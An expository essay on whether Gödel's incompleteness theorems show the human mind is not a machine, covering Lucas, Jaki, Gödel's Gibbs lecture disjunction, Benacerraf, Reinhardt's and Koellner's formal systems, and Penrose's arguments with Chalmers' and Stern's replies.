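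The Gödel sentence of every consistent system is true, so the problem comes from inconsistent machines. Because no program can separate these from the consistent ones, any computable rule that covers all the consistent machines also covers some inconsistent ones. The Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false, and a finite calculation refutes it. Anyone who asserted it would therefore contradict elementary arithmetic. Playing on a joke of Lucas's, Krajewski remarks that inconsistent humans include at least the philosophers who believe this proof of their superiority over machines.

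Lucas could escape by denying that he follows a rule. In the retrospect he distinguishes between refuting a particular machine, which is an exact procedure a computer could carry out, and a general "style of arguing", which an intelligent person can pick up and adapt but nobody can fully specify. He compares this to the way a mathematician who can refute a sceptic in each particular case sees that the general claim holds. He admits that this part of his case is "hand-waving", and that he cannot prove to a determined mechanist that people can always go on arguing this way.

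The theorem does not refute this reply, nor does it show that mechanism is true. A mind with non-mechanical powers could answer all the consistent machines and no others, and could stay consistent. But Lucas would then be assuming such powers in order to argue for them, so his premise would be very close to his conclusion. In a 1968 reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, reprinted as *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), he had already accepted that his argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

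### What is left of the claim

Some critics thought that Lucas's argument failed from the start because people die. Everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so a machine could store it all and play it back. Lucas cheerfully conceded this: "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me." He was concerned with what a living person *could* do. That seems the right way to understand the question, since a recording of someone's past answers is not a model of how they think. But it idealises both the person and the machine, and once we do that, we cannot cite what people have actually achieved as evidence that they could defeat every machine.

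Lucas also never denied that people might one day build a mind. In 1961 he discussed Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might behave quite differently from a simple one, and agreed that it might "begin to have a mind of its own". He said it would then no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act", but a new mind that people had made from valves and relays instead of by having children. In the 1996 talk he mentioned a similar possibility using silicon.

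This concession is narrower than it sounds. Lucas defined a machine as something whose operation we can understand from the operation of its parts, each of which follows fixed rules or chooses at random from a fixed set of options. A digital computer running a program fits this definition, however complicated the program. So on Lucas's view an artificial mind is possible only if it works in a way that no program describes. His remarks about valves and silicon show that he did not object to the material. His claim was about how minds operate, and its truth does not depend on whether engineers succeed in building an artificial one.

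Krajewski illustrates what Gödel's theorems leave possible with a robot called Luke. Machines can in principle build machines more complicated than themselves, so one can imagine a colony of robots on the Moon that evolves for many generations and eventually produces Luke, whose mathematical abilities exactly match Lucas's. Luke is a Turing machine, but his program is too intricate for Lucas, or for Luke, to analyse. Lucas can say that *if* Luke is consistent, then Luke's Gödel sentence is true. Luke can say the same about himself, and about Lucas. Neither can prove that Luke is consistent, and neither can discover that they are equivalent.

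Gödel's theorems do show that if a person's mathematical output is exactly the theorems of a consistent machine, that person cannot prove the arithmetical statement that the machine is consistent, because the machine cannot prove it. So if human mathematics comes from a machine, either the machine is inconsistent or humans cannot prove the statement that expresses its consistency. They might be unable to prove it because they do not know which machine it is, or because they know its program but cannot tell whether the machine is consistent.

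The American logician Emil Post came close to this conclusion before Lucas. In a paper written in 1941 but not published until 1965, Post wrote that once someone has made a machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". On reflection, he decided that this shows only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can", not that man is not a machine. Even the weaker claim goes slightly too far, because people might construct such a machine without being able to prove it consistent.

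## Was Jaki right that reasoning about mathematics cannot be built into a machine?

Like Lucas, Stanley Jaki used Gödel to argue that the mind is not a machine. Lucas argued against machines one at a time, using a different Gödel sentence for each, while Jaki argued that no machine can reason *about* mathematics. He made this case in his book *Brain, Mind and Computers* (1969) and summarised it in a 1972 article with the same title.

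According to the article, Jaki was a priest teaching theology in 1952 who wanted to base a watertight proof of God's existence on modern physics. He then lost his voice after a surgical mishap, gave up teaching and took a doctorate in physics. He never found his proof, concluded that physics can neither prove nor refute God's existence, and started collecting what physicists themselves had said about the limits of their subject. That work became *The Relevance of Physics*, and his book on computers began as a chapter of it.

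### The argument from consistency proofs

Most of the case against mechanism in Jaki (1972), in *Brain, Mind and Computers*, is that brain research, psychology and the study of language had all failed to explain thought in terms of quantities. He saves Gödel for arithmetic, where the mechanist seems strongest. The argument has five steps:

1. Counting makes sense only if it follows consistent laws. Unless someone can prove these laws consistent, nothing guarantees that 2 + 2 is always 4.
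2. By Gödel's second theorem, no sufficiently broad set of such laws contains its own consistency proof. The proof needs assumptions from outside, which need further assumptions in turn, and so on.
3. These steps are *metamathematical*, meaning that they are about mathematics. Jaki thought that a more courageous age would have called them metaphysical.
4. Metamathematical steps "cannot have by definition quantitative symbolization", so nobody can build them into a computer as machine parts.
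5. People can take such steps, so the mind is not a machine.

In the first step, Jaki confuses being consistent with having a proof of consistency. People counted successfully for thousands of years before anyone looked for such a proof, and a pocket calculator doesn't need one either. But Jaki could drop this step. People sometimes prove a system consistent from outside the system, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic, and Jaki could ask whether a machine could do the same.

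Jaki's answer depends on the fourth step, which is wrong. Metamathematics studies formal systems, and Gödel's code numbers turn claims about their proofs, including Con(F), into statements about whole numbers. If metamathematical claims had no quantitative symbols, there would be no Con(F), and therefore no second theorem for Jaki to cite. He seems to have confused "not provable within the system" with "not expressible in symbols".

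### Computers that check Gödel's proofs

People have also built metamathematical reasoning into computers. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar, a doctoral student at the University of Texas, used the Boyer–Moore theorem prover to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem. The proof was about a theory of *hereditarily finite sets*, which are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Shankar later turned his thesis into the book *Metamathematics, Machines, and Gödel's Proof*.

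In 2005 Russell O'Connor checked Rosser's version of the first theorem with the proof assistant Coq. In *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, he describes how he coded formulas and proofs as whole numbers and proved that simple programs can compute the necessary operations on the codes. He then showed that a weak system of arithmetic is *essentially incomplete*, meaning roughly that no consistent formal system extending it is complete.

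O'Connor also proved in Coq that PA is consistent. Such a proof in a stronger system usually shows that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and that its rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. Coq's logic can express this argument, but PA cannot. Jaki said nobody could build this kind of consistency proof, made from outside the system, into a computer.

Lawrence Paulson checked both of Gödel's theorems in 2013, using the proof assistant Isabelle. His account, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), describes this as apparently the first machine check of the second theorem. Paulson followed a detailed proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski, who had also used hereditarily finite sets instead of PA. Sets make the coding easier, because a list of formulas can be represented directly as a set rather than as the exponents in a product of primes.

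Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi have since checked both theorems in Lean. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) distinguishes between *formalizing* a piece of reasoning, which means expressing it in a formal system, and *mechanizing* it, which means getting a computer to verify it. Jaki's fourth step implies that even formalizing metamathematics is impossible.

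Saitou and Noguchi also checked a theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1976 about a logic called GL. Its language has "not", "and" and "implies", together with a symbol for "it is provable that". One of its laws is a version of the second incompleteness theorem: if 0 = 1 is not provable, then it is not provable that 0 = 1 is not provable. Solovay showed that the laws of GL are exactly the general principles in this language that PA can prove about its own provability. GL is decidable, so a computer can determine whether any proposed principle is one of these laws, and can therefore answer every question in this one small branch of metamathematics.

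Jaki could object that in most of these cases people found the proof and the computer only checked it, but this objection is weaker than it used to be. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) reports an experiment with the AI model Claude and the proof assistant Agda. The aim was to turn an outline of the second theorem's proof, from R. Guard's 1963 lecture notes, into a proof that Agda would accept. The notes had typos and gaps, so the work required substantial reconstruction as well as translation.

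### No checker proves itself consistent

O'Connor used Coq to prove PA consistent. If Coq's own logic is consistent, Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of its consistency within Coq. The same is true of Isabelle and Lean. A proof assistant can still prove that the incompleteness theorems apply to its own logic if that logic is consistent, but it cannot prove that the logic is consistent.

Jaki could therefore make a narrower claim, that every machine depends on some assumption whose consistency it cannot prove. This is true of any machine that proves only the theorems of one consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. But it does not separate machines from people unless people can do better, and Jaki's second step suggests that they can't. If every outside assumption needs a further proof, nobody can finish the chain of proofs. People stop when they reach assumptions they find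 convincing, and a programmer can give a machine the same assumptions.

For example, Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine a mathematician who accepts that Lean is free of contradiction because of work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro, who compared logics of this kind with set theory. Bresolin and Mamino make the comparison more precise. They show that Lean proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with added axioms about inaccessible cardinals does. So a mathematician who trusts Lean on these statements is also trusting the strengthened ZFC, which nobody has proved consistent without assuming something stronger. A computer could check a consistency proof for Lean that used a stronger set theory, but it would then rely on that theory, just as the mathematician would.

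To save his conclusion, Jaki would have to show that people can recognise that a system is consistent in cases where no machine could. Lucas made essentially the same claim, and the same objections apply. Jaki himself did not want to rely on it.

### Do machines add?

Jaki ends his discussion of Gödel by warning against the popular argument that minds are superior to machines because they can formulate Gödel's theorem. He thought this conceded far too much, because it implies that machines can do easier things, such as adding, taking square roots and proving theorems of geometry. He called this the worst fallacy in the modern debate. "Machines do not add, they do not calculate", he wrote, any more than a gutter adds when it collects millions of raindrops. In his view, a computer collects electrical impulses and sends them along fixed routes, and it takes a mind to find meaning in each step.

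Jaki's claim that computers do not add is independent of incompleteness. Presburger's theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, so a computer can in principle correctly answer every question that can be put in the theory's language. Jaki would still have said that the computer does not add. If he was right, he did not need Gödel's theorem to argue that machines fall short of minds, because they already do so on a sum like 2 + 2.

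The philosopher John Searle published a better-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Like Jaki, he thought handling symbols by rules does not give them meaning. But Searle thought understanding is a biological product of the brain, whereas Jaki attributed it to an immaterial mind.

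The best reply to Jaki separates two meanings of "add". In one sense, a thing adds if it reliably produces the sum of any two numbers we give it. An electronic adder does this, but a gutter does not, because nobody can give it two numbers and read off their sum. Adding in the other sense requires understanding what the numbers are. If mechanism is only the claim that a machine could match people's mathematical output, the machine needs to add only in the first sense, and Jaki's objection does not apply.

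Jaki has a stronger case against the claim that a machine could have a mind. The figures on a calculator's display mean numbers only because people read them that way. But a machine at the gate of a field could count the sheep going in and shut the gate after the twentieth. Its internal states would keep track of the sheep even if nobody ever looked at them, though it is debatable whether this amounts to a primitive kind of meaning.

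Jaki's description of the computer also fits the brain, whose cells pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. No single cell understands addition, so if a system could add only when its parts understood addition, brains would not add either. Jaki could accept that and say that the mind does the adding, but this assumes that the mind is separate from the brain, which the comparison with the gutter was supposed to support.

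### What Jaki was defending

Jaki said he was defending *dualism*, the view that a human being has an immaterial mind or soul as well as a body. He described his contribution as negative. He had tried to show that dualism's opponents claimed far more than they had established, not to produce "a resounding proof" of dualism. He thought they had won people over by creating an intellectual atmosphere rather than by argument, and he wanted to dispel it.

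Jaki had two main reasons for thinking this mattered. The first was the Christian belief in life after death. When a younger theologian told him that dualism was outmoded, Jaki asked whether the man would still exist after his body was cremated and the ashes scattered in a river. The second was moral. Jaki feared that if people were only mechanisms, ethics would become a record of how they happen to behave, and any behaviour would be acceptable once enough people adopted it. He thought inalienable rights depended on there being something "eternal and spiritual" in every person. These concerns are serious reasons to hope that dualism is true, but they are not evidence for it.

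Jaki also appealed to history, writing that the great pioneers of computing, from Pascal and Leibniz to John von Neumann, had all insisted that computers do not think. He was especially annoyed that modern writers neglected the religious side of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Babbage had argued that a machine can follow one rule for a very long time and then depart from it once, as its maker planned, and that a miracle could be the same kind of planned exception. Jaki was right that this was an important part of Babbage's thought. But the pioneers' opinions do not settle whether computers can think, and his list leaves out Turing, who argued that machines could.

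In a comment published in the same issue as Jaki's article, Richard Bube, a materials scientist at Stanford, objected that Jaki wrote as if the only choices were strict dualism and a materialism that treats the soul as an illusion. Bube, also a Christian, preferred to think of the soul as real but *emergent*, a property that a living system has because of how its parts interact, even though none of the parts has it. If that is possible, Jaki cannot infer that a machine is unable to do something just because its parts are, and showing that mechanism is false would not establish dualism.

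Bube also compared the soul to a pianist and the body to a piano, with the person as the music they make together. In a short reply, *No Other Options*, Jaki (1972) rejected this picture as a mechanistic distortion that went back to Descartes. He wrote that the core of the person is personal identity, the "I". He later described the mind as being in "the most intimate symbiosis with the body" and depending on it for everything it does.

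### Jaki on artificial intelligence in 1988

In 1972 Jaki cited the failure of machine translation as evidence against mechanism. He was more careful by April 1988, when he spoke at a symposium on artificial intelligence in Kentucky. *Language, Logic, Logos* (Jaki 1988) gives opponents of AI ten guidelines, the first of which is not to rely on the difficulty of programming human language and reasoning. He still enjoyed the difficulties, such as the comma that turns "God save the Queen" into a cry of despair, but he expected programmers to advance "by leaps and bounds". He compared critics who pointed to the failures of computers with theologians who had used gaps in science as evidence for God and lost that evidence when scientists filled the gaps.

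This was good advice and still is, but it conflicts with his earlier argument. In 1988 Jaki wrote that there seemed to be no limit to what computers could take in where form and content nearly coincide, and he named mathematics as the main example. That leaves little room for mathematical proofs that nobody can put into symbols. He still maintained that a machine cannot "go outside itself" for a proof of its own consistency, but he now thought that only people "overawed by mathematics or formalization" would see a crucial argument against AI in Gödel's theorems.

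His second guideline was never to concede that a machine understands anything. He thought critics had already lost the argument if they allowed machines ordinary understanding and denied them only creativity or purpose. Once a computer understood a single word, he saw no principled way to deny that it could learn all the others. This meant that neither the successes nor the failures of computers could be evidence for or against Jaki's position.

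Jaki therefore needed another reason to think that machines understand nothing, and he found one in the generality of words. The word "bench" applies to any number of benches, whereas every part of a machine is one particular thing. He concluded that no machine can know a word. He similarly argued that no signal can adequately represent an atom, in the old sense of something indivisible, because every signal can be divided.

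A symbol does not need to share the properties of what it stands for. The written word "atom" divides into four letters, yet people use it for something indivisible. Each written copy of "bench" is one particular set of marks, but it is general because people apply it to many benches. A machine made of particular parts can likewise sort many objects into benches and other things. Jaki would have replied that sorting benches is not understanding what a bench is. That may be true, but it does not follow from the machine's parts being particular things.

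## What did Gödel and Penrose conclude about minds and machines?

Gödel agreed with Lucas and Jaki that the human mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. He explained what he thought they did prove in his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society at Brown University. The lecture was published only in 1995, after his death. In *The Ethics of Logic*, Barcsák (2025) uses it to ask whether working with formal systems brings ethical commitments. By 1995, Roger Penrose had published two arguments for the conclusion that Gödel believed but could not prove.

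### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel distinguished *objective* mathematics, which consists of all true mathematical statements, from *subjective* mathematics, which consists of all the statements people can prove. For arithmetic, let T be the set of true statements and K the set of statements that an ideal human mathematician could prove by any means, not just within one formal system. This mathematician has unlimited time and paper and makes no mistakes. A statement is absolutely undecidable if K contains neither it nor its negation.

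In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) finds three claims in the lecture. The first is that no sound formal system proves everything in T. If all the theorems of a formal system F are true, then F is consistent, so Con(F) is a truth that F does not prove.

On the second claim, Gödel said that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that a system's axioms and rules are correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that they are correct also sees that they are consistent, which the system itself does not prove. So K goes beyond every system that the ideal mathematician can prove sound.

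Mathematicians can prove Con(PA) in a stronger system that also covers sets of numbers, prove that system consistent in one that covers sets of such sets, and so on. This shows that K is not the output of any system in that series, but not that K goes beyond every formal system. There may be another system, F\*, that proves exactly the statements in K but that nobody can prove sound. Gödel said that a mind equivalent to such a machine would be unable to understand its own functioning completely and would mistake this inability for boundlessness.

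The third claim is the disjunction, which comes from asking what would follow if F\* existed:

1. F\* proves exactly the statements in K.
2. Everything in K is true, so F\* is sound and therefore consistent.
3. Con(F\*) is therefore true, but F\* does not prove it.
4. K therefore does not contain Con(F\*).
5. K does not contain the negation of Con(F\*) either, because the negation is false.
6. Con(F\*) is therefore absolutely undecidable.

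So either no machine can match K, or some arithmetical statements are absolutely undecidable. Gödel described these statements as problems about whole-number solutions of equations. He wrote that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some such problems are absolutely unsolvable, and added that both might be true.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". This is right given the assumptions about K, but step 2 assumes that the ideal mathematician never proves anything false, which mathematics cannot establish. If K were inconsistent and contained every statement, a machine could match it, and nothing would be absolutely undecidable.

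### Why Gödel believed the first alternative

Gödel, like Hilbert, was convinced that people can in principle answer every mathematical question. Together with the disjunction, this implies that the mind is not a machine. If K contains every arithmetical truth and nothing false, no machine can list it. So anyone who thinks people could solve every problem in arithmetic must reject mechanism, unless they think people also prove falsehoods.

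The logician Hao Wang, who talked with Gödel at length in the 1970s, recorded his reasons. Gödel thought that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. He also cited parts of number theory that mathematicians have developed completely and whose beauty impressed him, such as the theory of quadratic equations in two unknowns. These examples are weak evidence, because mathematicians finished those parts only because the questions there turned out to be manageable, and the rest of arithmetic may not be like them.

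Gödel also expected that someone would eventually prove that the mind is not a machine. According to Wang, he said that solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth and provability, would give "a clear proof that mind is not machine". In 1972 he gave Wang a summary, which Krajewski quotes, saying that on the results so far, a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and people might even discover it empirically. But he said they could not prove that it was equivalent, or that it yielded only correct theorems.

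Gödel thought both alternatives counted against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, its workings cannot be reduced to those of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. He also argued that if some problems are absolutely undecidable, mathematics is not just our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates.

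The second of these arguments is doubtful. John Conway invented the Game of Life but wrongly guessed that no pattern in it could grow forever, and others soon found one that does. Gödel anticipated objections like this and replied that people who build machines work with material they did not create, and that if mathematics were similar, its material would be something objective. But a philosopher who thinks we create mathematics need only say that we choose the rules. It takes further argument to show that the consequences of those rules are objects that exist independently of us.

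### Benacerraf and "know thyself"

In 1967, when Gödel's lecture was still unpublished, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to find the best argument Lucas could have given. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, later republished online (Benacerraf, 2003), he concluded that the argument shows something about self-knowledge but does not refute mechanism.

Take a mathematician, Anna, and suppose that everything she can prove is true. Suppose also that there is a machine W, whose program she can read, with three properties:

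- (a) Anna can prove that W's theorems include Robinson arithmetic.
- (b) Anna can prove that she is able to prove everything W proves.
- (c) W proves everything Anna can prove.

Since everything Anna can prove is true, her theorems are consistent, and she can work this out for herself. By (b), she can therefore prove that W is consistent. By (a), and because she has W's program, she can express this as the arithmetical statement Con(W). By (c), W also proves Con(W). Gödel's second theorem then implies that W is inconsistent. But Anna can prove everything W proves, so she is inconsistent too, which contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths.

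Lucas would reject (c) and conclude that Anna can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf pointed out that the contradiction shows only that (a), (b) and (c) cannot all be true. Anna may be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to work out. Benacerraf concluded that if he was a Turing machine, his nature prevented him from obeying Socrates' injunction "Know thyself".

This argument requires knowing the machine's program. Someone who sees only the theorems that come out of a sealed box cannot write down the box's Gödel sentence, because that requires knowing the box's rules. The contradiction arises even if Anna does not recognise W as herself. If someone shows her another machine that runs her program, she cannot prove both that it contains basic arithmetic and that she can prove everything it proves.

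One person who heard this result concluded that psychology is impossible, and Benacerraf declined to take sides. The conclusion seems much too strong. Psychologists rely on evidence rather than mathematical proof, and they might gather excellent evidence that a certain program produces all of Anna's mathematics. They would then have good evidence that Con(W) is true, and Anna could accept it on that basis. Benacerraf's argument shows only that she can't *prove* it by the methods that W captures.

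In an appendix, Benacerraf raised a more serious problem for his own argument. Gödel's coding method lets one construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "Anna cannot prove S". If Anna could prove S, S would be true, and so she could not prove it. She therefore cannot prove S. But this reasoning is itself a proof of S, and Anna can follow it. The assumption that everything she can prove is true therefore leads to a contradiction, without any mention of machines. Benacerraf hoped that his result would survive once someone found the right principles for "what I can prove", but he did not supply them.

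### Knowing that one is a machine without knowing which

The American logician William Reinhardt found suitable principles in the 1980s. He worked with systems that add to PA a symbol K for "it is absolutely provable that". The symbol attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code number. This makes it impossible to construct Benacerraf's sentence S. The symbol obeys four principles:

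- K(A) holds whenever A is a law of logic.
- If K(A implies B) and K(A), then K(B).
- If K(A), then A.
- If K(A), then K(K(A)).

The ideal mathematician also knows these principles and the axioms of PA. Koellner uses a version called EAT, which adds the standard truth rules for sentences that do not contain the word "true". Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this setting, so Gödel's informal argument can be made exact.

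EAT also makes it possible to separate three versions of mechanism that are easy to confuse:

| Thesis | Consistent with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does this | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine of which the mathematician knows that it does this | No | Reinhardt |

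The last thesis fails for the reason Gödel gave. If the mathematician knows that her theorems are exactly those of a machine F, and knows that whatever she can prove is true, then she knows that F is sound and therefore consistent. Since F proves everything she knows, F proves its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Reinhardt conjectured that the second thesis is consistent, and Carlson proved it in 2000 with a much harder construction. People often know that something exists without knowing which thing it is. Most people know that they have a blood group, for example, but many do not know which. Anna could similarly know that she is a machine without knowing which one, though she could never find out, at least if she had to rely on proof.

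These results show that nobody can refute mechanism using only the principles of EAT. They do not show that mechanism is true, since a consistent theory can be false. Koellner thinks that EAT covers every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made about proof and truth. It also includes the assumption that the mathematician has unlimited logical ability, which strongly favors their side. If even this mathematician might be a machine, Lucas needs a further premise to show that real people are not.

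### Penrose's first argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that human thinking involves something no computer can reproduce. Gödel had concluded that the mind cannot be reduced to the brain, but Penrose thought that the brain itself does something uncomputable, and that physicists would need a new theory to explain it. He suggested that the process involves quantum gravity in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells.

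Penrose's first argument begins from Gödel's second claim. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths with a "knowably sound algorithm", meaning one they could know to be sound. This is correct, but they might still use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose tried to rule this out by arguing that any such algorithm corresponds to a formal system whose axioms and rules we could examine. We would see that the axioms were true, and we would not be relying on rules we found "fundamentally dubious", so we could know that the whole system was sound.

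Chalmers (1995) gave a convincing reply in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. The algorithm might simulate an entire human brain, taking in a statement and eventually answering "yes" or "no". Logicians can turn any such program into a formal system with the same output, but the rules of that system may be as complicated as the brain. People would be unable to analyse these rules, but would not find them dubious.

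Penrose could say that an ideal mathematician would be able to analyse any system. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018, when Koellner chose the example, nobody knew whether it was. An ideal mathematician might still have been able to find out. But she would need powers that no machine has to determine whether *every* formal system is consistent, so Penrose, like Lucas, would be assuming what he set out to prove.

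Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found several technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose wrote that one can add either the Gödel sentence or its negation to any consistent system without creating a contradiction. This is true of the negation but not always of the Gödel sentence. PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, but its Gödel sentence implies Con(PA), so adding that sentence creates a contradiction. Penrose also misclassified the statement that a system is ω-consistent, which is more complicated than a universal arithmetical statement.

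In his reply to Feferman and eight other reviewers, Penrose (1996) accepted these corrections and changed later printings of the book, but said that none of them affected his case. Feferman had also thought that the errors alone did not refute it. He already considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view. He thought mathematicians find proofs through "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", which is very different from searching through every proof in a formal system. This is a good description of how people work, but it does not show that a machine could not reach the same theorems in another way.

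Feferman also questioned Penrose's view that people come to trust a system by grasping what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. He pointed out that logicians can sometimes prove a system consistent by reducing it to another that they have better reason to trust, without believing that the first system's infinite sets exist. People may therefore accept Gödel sentences without the special insight into mathematical reality that Penrose attributed to them.

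### The second argument

Penrose was surprised that only Chalmers, of the nine reviewers, discussed what he considered the central new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. It is more ingenious than the first, because it doesn't require anyone to analyse a complicated system and see that it is sound. Anna can reason as follows about any formal system F:

1. Suppose that I am F. (This is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people".)
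2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. F′ therefore has a Gödel sentence, G(F′), which is true and which F′ does not prove.
4. I have now proved "If I am F, then G(F′)". Since F captures all my methods, F proves this as well.
5. F′ has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

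Chalmers presented the argument with a stronger supposition, "I *know* that I am F". The argument would then show only that Anna could never discover that she was F, even by studying her own brain. Penrose replied that "I am F" is enough, and that he had therefore reached the stronger conclusion that Anna cannot *be* any formal system that people could know.

Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones, but he found a deeper problem in step 2. This step requires Anna to be certain that her own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine.

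Let B(A) mean that Anna believes A with complete certainty. Chalmers assumed that she can do ordinary arithmetic, draw simple logical conclusions and recognise her own beliefs. Gödel's method provides a sentence S equivalent to "not B(S)", and Anna can reason as follows. "If I believed S, I would believe that I believed it. But S is equivalent to my not believing it, so I would also believe that I did not. My beliefs would then be inconsistent. I am certain that they are consistent, so I do not believe S." But "I do not believe S" is equivalent to S, so Anna has convinced herself of S and her beliefs are now inconsistent.

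This is a serious objection to Penrose. If his assumptions about Anna already contradict one another, adding "I am F" also leads to a contradiction, so the contradiction gives no reason to reject "I am F". Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty. The logicians Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro also found the argument inconclusive.

### Can Penrose avoid the paradox?

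Penrose answered that Anna can trust herself as long as she limits that trust to certain kinds of statement. He limited the argument to universal arithmetical statements, which he expressed as claims that a given program never stops. He imagined a being that correctly answers every question of this kind. It can privately be sure that all its answers are right without contradicting itself. The troublesome sentence S is about the being's own beliefs, so it is not one of the statements the being has to judge.

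The example shows that a limited kind of self-trust is consistent, but it does not make the argument valid. Stern observes in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that restricting the principles to arithmetical statements makes two of the steps invalid. The statement "If I am F, then G(F′)" is about Anna, so it is not purely arithmetical. If F has to capture only her arithmetical theorems, it need not prove this statement, and step 4 fails.

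Step 2 fails for a related reason. The arithmetical statements F proves might all be true, but F might also prove the false statement "I am not F". Adding "I am F" would then make F′ inconsistent, even though the new axiom is true. To rule this out, Penrose has to assume that F is also sound about Anna, but once the argument covers statements about what she can prove, the paradox returns. He would need a restriction that allows "If I am F, then G(F′)" but excludes sentences like S, and Stern sees no obvious restriction that works.

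Another option is to use a separate notion of truth, so that the principle about Anna becomes "whatever Anna can prove is true". Stern shows that the steps of Penrose's argument then need three principles about truth:

- If a statement holds, then it is true.
- If "A implies B" and A are both true, then B is true.
- An arithmetical statement is true exactly if it holds.

The liar paradox makes these principles inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L held, it would be true by the first principle, contradicting L. So L does not hold, which means that L is true. Since "not L" holds, it is also true by the first principle. By ordinary logic and the second principle, "0 = 1" is then true, and by the third, 0 = 1. Stern also considers restricting some of the principles to sentences that do not contain the word "true", but then a sentence about what can be proved leads to a similar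 contradiction.

Stern does find theories of truth in which one can prove that no machine matches the mathematician if all her theorems are true. In these theories, neither the liar sentence L nor "not L" is true, so "L or not L" is not true either. Every machine that uses standard logic proves "A or not A" for every sentence A, including L. The mathematician proves only truths, so she does not prove "L or not L" and therefore differs from every such machine. But she differs by proving *less* than the machine does, and the difference concerns the liar sentence rather than arithmetic. Stern rightly considers this a peculiarity of the theories and not a convincing argument against mechanism.

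### Neither alternative can be settled

Gödel had hoped that solving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this idea with a system called DTK, which builds on Feferman's 2008 theory of truth. DTK allows sentences to refer to their own truth and provability, but it separates *determinate* sentences, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as the liar sentence. All arithmetical sentences are determinate. When DTK proves a sentence, it can derive that the mathematician knows that sentence only if it also proves that the sentence is determinate.

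This restriction removes the paradoxes and blocks Penrose's argument. "I am F" is not determinate when it covers every sentence in the language of DTK, so it doesn't follow that Anna knows what she seemed to prove in step 4.

Koellner proved Gödel's disjunction in DTK, which says that either no machine matches the mathematician's arithmetic or some arithmetical statement is absolutely undecidable. He also showed that, if DTK proves no false arithmetical statements, it can neither prove nor refute either alternative. These results still hold under stronger principles about what the mathematician can prove. Koellner gives reasons to expect the same from any plausible theory of truth.

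Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, argue that DTK nevertheless reveals a difference between minds and machines. They claim that if a machine matches the mathematician on all arithmetical statements, there is some determinate statement outside arithmetic that she can know but the machine cannot prove. Even if this is right, it does not affect mechanism as a thesis about mathematical output. They also stress that this difference does not make the mind superior, because a machine might prove arithmetical statements that no human could know.

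They add that people could not know that such a machine was consistent, but this is not quite right. If we know that PA is consistent, we also know that PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, and that theory proves not-Con(PA), which nobody can know because it is false. Their argument works with "sound" in place of "consistent". If people knew that a machine proved only truths, they could learn each of its theorems by running it, so it could not prove anything beyond their reach.

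### Who is the ideal mathematician?

The debate about K concerns what people could prove *in principle*, which is hard to define, and not the finite number of proofs they will ever write down. The mathematician in EAT knows every law of logic, though most of these laws contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, notes that Gödel and Lucas had a single ideal mathematician in mind, whereas Penrose meant the mathematical community. This difference could matter because if half the community came to accept an axiom about infinite sets and the other half accepted its negation, the community's theorems would be inconsistent.

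Whether mechanism is true depends heavily on how one idealises the mathematician. If she may use only the axioms and rules that people have already stated exactly, a machine can list everything she can prove, so mechanism is true by definition. If she can instead check infinitely many numbers one after another and then report the result, she can decide every universal arithmetical statement, which no machine can do, so mechanism is false by definition.

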